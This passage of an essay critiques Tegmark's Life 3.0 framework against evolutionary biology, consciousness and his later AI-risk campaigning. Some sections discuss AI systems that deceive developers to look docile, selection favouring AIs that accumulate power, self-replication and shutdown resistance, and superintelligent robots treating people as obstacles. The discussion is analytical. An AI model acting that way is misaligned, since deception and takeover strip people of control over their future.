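- simple cells merged into complex ones with a nucleus;
- sexual reproduction appeared;
- single cells formed multicellular bodies;
- some animals, such as ants, formed colonies in which most members do not breed.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's own list also includes human societies with language. In their view, the transitions all involve a change in how information passes from one generation to the next. In many of them, things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply energy to complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria that ended up inside another cell. Some of their genes have since moved into the host's DNA, so they can no longer live on their own. Each such merger also needs some way to stop the parts from reproducing at the expense of the whole, and cancer develops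 when that control fails in a body.

Nearly all of this happens within Life 1.0. Tegmark puts a bacterium and an oak tree in the same stage because neither designs anything, although several major transitions separate them. Language is the only event that matters in both schemes. Tegmark's three stages are therefore a poor summary of the history of life, but most of that history doesn't bear on his question of how much control living things have over what they become. The biologists' scheme does expose a gap in his, because it requires an account of what gets inherited. Richer asks what Life 3.0 inherits and finds only Tegmark's passing remark that the human-protecting goals people program into a friendly AI would serve as its genes.

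Tyler is right that the numbers are premature, but Tegmark had no agreed list of evolutionary transitions to adopt instead. Szathmáry dropped sex from his own list in 2015, and biologists are still proposing new systems, such as the one with six types in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, published in January 2026.

Two other schemes resemble Tegmark's more closely. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* summarises the inventor Ray Kurzweil's six epochs, which begin before life, with physics and chemistry, and end with intelligence spreading through the whole universe. Tyler's own *Tower of optimisation* (2011) has eleven floors, from random search up to entirely engineered agents, with learning, culture and genetic engineering on separate floors. He named the floors rather than numbering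 them so that he could insert new ones. The tower classifies chimpanzees and gene-edited babies more neatly than Tegmark's scheme but is much harder to remember.

### AI as part of a new individual

The research on major transitions also suggests a different role for AI. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) compare the growing dependence of people and AI on each other with the merger that produced complex cells. People might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people date and which jobs they get.

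A partnership like this becomes an evolutionary individual only if the pair reproduces as a pair. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests this could happen simply if society gave every child an AI copied from the ones the child's parents used. Children's AIs would then resemble their parents' AIs, just as children resemble their parents. If some combinations of person and AI left more descendants than others, natural selection would act on the combination. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that current language models don't meet this condition, because companies retrain and update them but they have no offspring. Families already hand down devices and accounts, but this is only a very early step, and he calls the analysis speculative.

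Tegmark pictures AI as a new living thing that takes charge of its own design. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that it could instead become one component of a living thing, as mitochondria did. In their scenario, AI would not need general intelligence or the ability to design a chip or run a factory, but it would have to pass reliably from parents to children. A superintelligence that everyone rented from the same company might qualify as Life 3.0 if it could redesign and reproduce itself, yet still not form a new individual with its users. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human and an AI could form a single unit of evolution without forming a single mind.

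Rainey warns that people could become essential but subordinate parts of such a unit, even though they built AI. He compares this to the mitochondrion's position in the complex cell, which formed when two microbes merged. One microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes.

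## Would Life 3.0 continue humanity or replace it?

Whether people would have a place in Life 3.0, as a mitochondrion does in its cell, depends on who does the designing, which Tegmark's scheme leaves open. In Scientific American he distinguishes the stages by "life's ability to design itself", but "life" could mean one individual, a line of descent or everything alive on Earth.

### Who does the designing?

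Suppose a woman replaces her ageing organs with ones she designed, and later does the same with parts of her brain. She has redesigned her own hardware and survived the change. Now suppose that parents edit the genes of their embryos, and that their children later do the same. The family redesigns its hardware over the generations, but each member lives in a body that someone else chose. Finally, suppose people build an AI that designs its own successors and the factories that make them. Life on Earth now designs its own hardware, but human bodies, brains and lifespans are unchanged.

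Tegmark could call any of these cases Life 3.0. The woman has clearly been upgraded. In the AI case, "life" has been upgraded but people haven't, and the description would still be true if people died out.

Tegmark's wording moves between these meanings. John Wyatt (2020), a British doctor and ethicist, quotes him in a review of the book as saying that Life 1.0 cannot redesign itself "during its lifetime", a phrase that only makes sense for an individual. But when Tegmark writes that life must "undergo a final upgrade", he means life as a whole. His picture of self-improving AI fits a line of descent best, because each system makes its replacement instead of changing itself. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview from July 2026, he imagines ChatGPT-7 creating ChatGPT-8, which would create ChatGPT-9.

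Noema's *AI Is Life* argues that attempts to define life have failed because they focus on individuals instead of evolutionary lineages. If the things a lineage builds count as part of it, AI belongs to the human lineage, and an AI that outlived humans would in a sense continue humanity. That may be a sensible way to define life, but the lineage's survival would do little to make up for the loss of the people in it.

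Readers of the book interpret its prediction in opposite ways. Axios' *Life's third act* describes Life 3.0 as the point when humans and their machines dramatically improve human bodies, bringing immortality among other things. Wyatt describes it as non-human and post-biological. Both readings have support in the text, since Tegmark counts surgical implants as a small step beyond Life 2.0 but expects AI to bring the third stage.

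### A "final upgrade"

Tegmark describes Life 3.0 in the language of progress. He calls it "the master of its own destiny", free of its "evolutionary shackles", and says it could let the universe "fulfill its potential and wake up fully". Calling the change an "upgrade" suggests that something carries over, but it is uncertain whether anything human would. The upgrade is "final" only because the scheme has just two categories, hardware and software, and Life 3.0 designs both.

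Wyatt objects that this story turns humanity into a temporary stage on the way to post-biological life. He thinks Tegmark treats hardware as disposable, the human body as mostly a set of restrictions, and software as "the real jewel in the crown of life". He compares this to Platonism, the ancient view that the material world is inferior to a non-material one.

This is a fair description of the tone, since the extract mentions bodies mainly for what they can't do. But someone could accept Tegmark's claim that intelligence doesn't depend on its material and still value human bodies. Wyatt also quotes Tegmark's account of leaving a robotics exhibition at London's Science Museum in tears, wondering whether humanity was inevitably making itself obsolete, which he thought would be "poetically tragic". Tegmark also writes that the ultimate goals of life "are not predestined", which is hard to reconcile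 with the idea of a universe that has a potential to fulfil.

Jordan, in *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0*, complains that a book subtitled "Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" doesn't discuss what being human is. He also wants an account of the body as a biological ecosystem as well as a machine. The first complaint is weaker, because Tegmark does say what he thinks people should value about themselves. Near the end of the book, he suggests that we rename ourselves from *Homo sapiens*, the wise human, to *Homo sentiens*, the human that feels, since machines may become smarter than people but people would still have experiences.

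### Life without anyone to enjoy it

Tegmark uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, so being a conscious thing feels like something. He holds that without consciousness there is no beauty, meaning or purpose, and that a cosmos full of unconscious machines would therefore be a waste of space, however clever the machines were. He describes the universe before conscious life appeared as a "mindless zombie" in a passage that Wyatt quotes.

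Tegmark's definition of Life 3.0 doesn't require consciousness. A machine that copies itself, processes information and designs its own chips would qualify even if it felt nothing. Life 3.0 could therefore spread throughout the cosmos without being conscious, which would be a disaster by his own standard.

The same gap affects people who hope to upgrade themselves. Axios quotes Tegmark asking what the point would be of uploading yourself into a robot that acts like you but is a "mere unconscious zombie". He thinks this might amount to suicide from your point of view, even though your friends might not notice. The woman who replaced parts of her brain would also have been replaced rather than upgraded if the new parts had stopped her from feeling anything.

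Nobody has a test that could settle the matter. Seth thinks consciousness is more likely a property of life, in the ordinary biological sense that includes metabolism, than of computation. If he is right, something could be alive by Tegmark's definition but lack the kind of life that consciousness needs. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, reports that Hinton said in October that AI is already conscious and that people need to get on its side or they are "toast". If Hinton is right, AI meets Tegmark's condition for a valuable future, but feeling no longer distinguishes *Homo sentiens* from its machines.

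### Would designed life escape natural selection?

Tegmark thinks people have already begun to escape evolution. People evolved to feel lust because it leads to children, but birth control now lets them enjoy sex without having many. He concludes that human feelings, rather than genes, are now the ultimate authority. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that evolution will continue and, in the longer run, can select out people who tend to act against what spreads their genes.

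For example, suppose 99% of couples have two children and 1% have three, and that all the children marry within their own group and have as many children as their parents did. The group with larger families then grows by half each generation relative to everyone else, and becomes the majority after 12 generations, or a little over 300 years. Real children often choose differently from their parents, which slows the process but doesn't stop it as long as they inherit some of the tendency to have larger families.

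Selection doesn't require genes either, only copies that vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of further copies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI will meet these conditions. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will tend to adopt whichever systems help them most, including ones that deceive people or accumulate power. He expects selfish AI systems to outcompete those that put people's interests first.

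Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this looks more like domestication. Dog breeders select for obedience, which doesn't make dogs selfish. AI companies can likewise choose docile systems, because the people doing the selecting can plan ahead. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

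Their reply works only as long as people do the choosing and can tell what they are choosing, and neither is guaranteed. A system that deceives its developers well will look docile to them. And if Life 3.0 means AI that designs its own successors, people will no longer be doing the choosing.

An AI that designs its own hardware would still be subject to selection unless it had no rivals. It could copy itself perfectly, since computers can check a copy against the original and correct the errors, but it would never improve without redesigning itself, and every redesign creates a new variant. If several self-designing AIs competed for chips and electricity, the ones that put more effort into multiplying would become more common, whatever any of them preferred. Preventing this would take someone, or something, able to control how all of them reproduce. Tegmark expects a single dominant AI, but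 Hanson doubts there will be one.

### Descendants or conquerors

In one of the futures Tegmark considers, people come to see AI as their descendants. He compares them to parents, who are likely to be proud of a child who is smarter than they are, learns from them and achieves what they only dreamed of, even if they won't live to see it all. In another future, AI takes over. Tegmark calls the two "remarkably similar" because in both, humanity ends and AI inherits the world. The only difference he sees is how the last generations of people are treated.

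Tegmark then raises a doubt about the happier version: the robot children might only be pretending to share human values, and people are easy to fool. He asks whether any guarantee about how AIs will behave after humans are gone could make people feel good about the arrangement.

Hanson replies sarcastically that his own children have never assured him that they aren't pretending either, so now he will demand that they "rigorously prove their absolute loyalty" to his values. His serious point is that no generation gets guarantees from the next one, and that present-day people hold values that would have horrified many of their ancestors. In his view, Tegmark is asking for a kind of control over the future that nobody has ever had.

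Hanson is right that certainty is too much to ask for, but parents have plenty of evidence about their children. A child has a human brain and human needs, and spends many years weaker than its parents and dependent on them. Generations also overlap, so older people can argue with younger ones as values change. Children vary, so one who turns out cruel doesn't make the others cruel, whereas a developer could copy one AI model a million times, along with any flaws it had. People know far less about what an AI will want than what a child will want, and a mistake would be harder to correct.

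Tegmark also leaves out a distinction that his own views imply. If consciousness gives the future its value, it matters enormously whether humanity's successors are conscious. A gentle handover to unconscious machines would be kinder to the last people than a conquest, but the future after it would be just as much without value.

### From a survey of futures to a campaign

*Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen futures, including benevolent dictatorship, egalitarian utopia, enslavement and extinction. Tegmark reports no consensus on which of them people should want, and he mostly leaves the choice to his readers.

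He has since campaigned against some of them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Tegmark was blunter in October 2025. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) he said that smarter species put less smart ones in cages, as people do with tigers, and that a new species of superintelligent robots would by default be in charge. Most people, he said, would rather have tools they can control, such as AI that cures cancer.

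*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) turns that preference into a list of demands. The Mainstream's *Pro-Human Declaration outlines roadmap for responsible AI development* (2026) says that Tegmark helped to organise it, and his Future of Life Institute promoted it. According to the institute, a coalition wrote the declaration's 33 principles over several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The signatories include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 300 organisations. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

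Another of the principles comes close to forbidding Life 3.0, which would have to replicate and redesign itself. Under this principle, nobody should design AI systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". Unlike the ban on superintelligence, this rule has no condition that would end it.

The declaration is also hard to reconcile with the more hopeful parts of the book. Its preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that favours altering or replacing humanity, and upgrading human bodies would alter it. The declaration also says that nobody should design AI to deserve legal personhood. A conscious AI would be the most likely to deserve it, and by Tegmark's standard only a conscious AI would be worth having as a descendant. He may not agree with every principle in a document that so many people negotiated, but together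 the principles leave little room for the robot children.

In October 2026 Tegmark discussed the subject with Keating, who had criticised his definition of life eight years earlier. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026) reports the conversation in Ukrainian. Tegmark said that people should see superintelligent AI as a new biological species as well as a tool. He described a species as something that can keep its complexity and copy itself, and said that AI can copy itself. His description almost repeats his 2017 definition of life word for word. Robots that outdid people in mind and body could clear land, build factories and make more robots.

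Tegmark asks whether people would still be in charge after Life 3.0 arrives and, if not, why they should agree to give up control. Superintelligent robots could be dangerous without hating anyone. Tegmark imagines them deciding to cover California with data centres. People would try to save their homes, and the robots would treat them as an obstacle and might justify harming them as self-defence.

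His description of what AI could become has barely changed since the book, but he now uses the definition that once included intelligent machines to warn about them. He now takes the side of people in particular, as in his question to Keating, whereas the "final upgrade" was good for life in general. He still believes, as he did in the book, that the outcome is a choice. When Democracy Now! asked him whether robots with humanlike bodies were inevitable, he said it was a mistake to ask what will happen, because people should ask what they want to happen.

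### Haseltine and Musk

William Haseltine, a biologist and former Harvard professor, thinks people have much less choice in the matter. In *A New Form Of Life* (2026), he argues that life is whatever reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and takes energy from its surroundings, and that AI already does all of these. Some object that AI isn't alive because it depends on hardware and electricity that people supply. He rejects this, pointing out that viruses depend on cells and humans depend on the Earth's atmosphere.

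That reply is sound, but the comparison with viruses is imperfect. A virus makes the cell it enters copy it, whereas AI models multiply mostly because people decide to run more of them, so present-day AI is more like a crop than a virus. Haseltine's definition also creates a problem for Tegmark, because if life must undergo selection, a Life 3.0 that had really escaped evolution would no longer be alive.

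Haseltine calls the emergence of this new life an "inevitable result" of the laws of the universe, and traces it back through the formation of stars and the heavier elements. But stars form without anyone deciding that they should, while companies decide whether to train a model and governments can stop them. Tegmark's favourite counterexample is human cloning, which he says in The Blaze is technically feasible but became so stigmatised that it didn't happen. This shows that people can decline to build something they know how to build, but it's a weaker guide to whether they will decline superintelligence, because a cloned baby offers a country no profit or military advantage. Tegmark answers on Democracy Now! that no government wants to lose power to a new species, so the United States and China share a reason to make a deal, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.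 This would work only if both governments believed they could lose control, because a government confident of controlling its own superintelligence would still have a reason to race.

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has moved in the opposite direction from Tegmark. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and hands over control. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk now says that filling this role could count as success if it helped superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still warns about the risks of AI.

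Wyatt accused Tegmark of treating humanity as a stage that matters for what comes afterwards, and Musk accepts that role for humanity. By Tegmark's 2017 standard, this would be a success only if the superintelligence were conscious. His 2026 question would remain even then, because a conscious and flourishing successor is not in itself a reason for people to give up control of their future.
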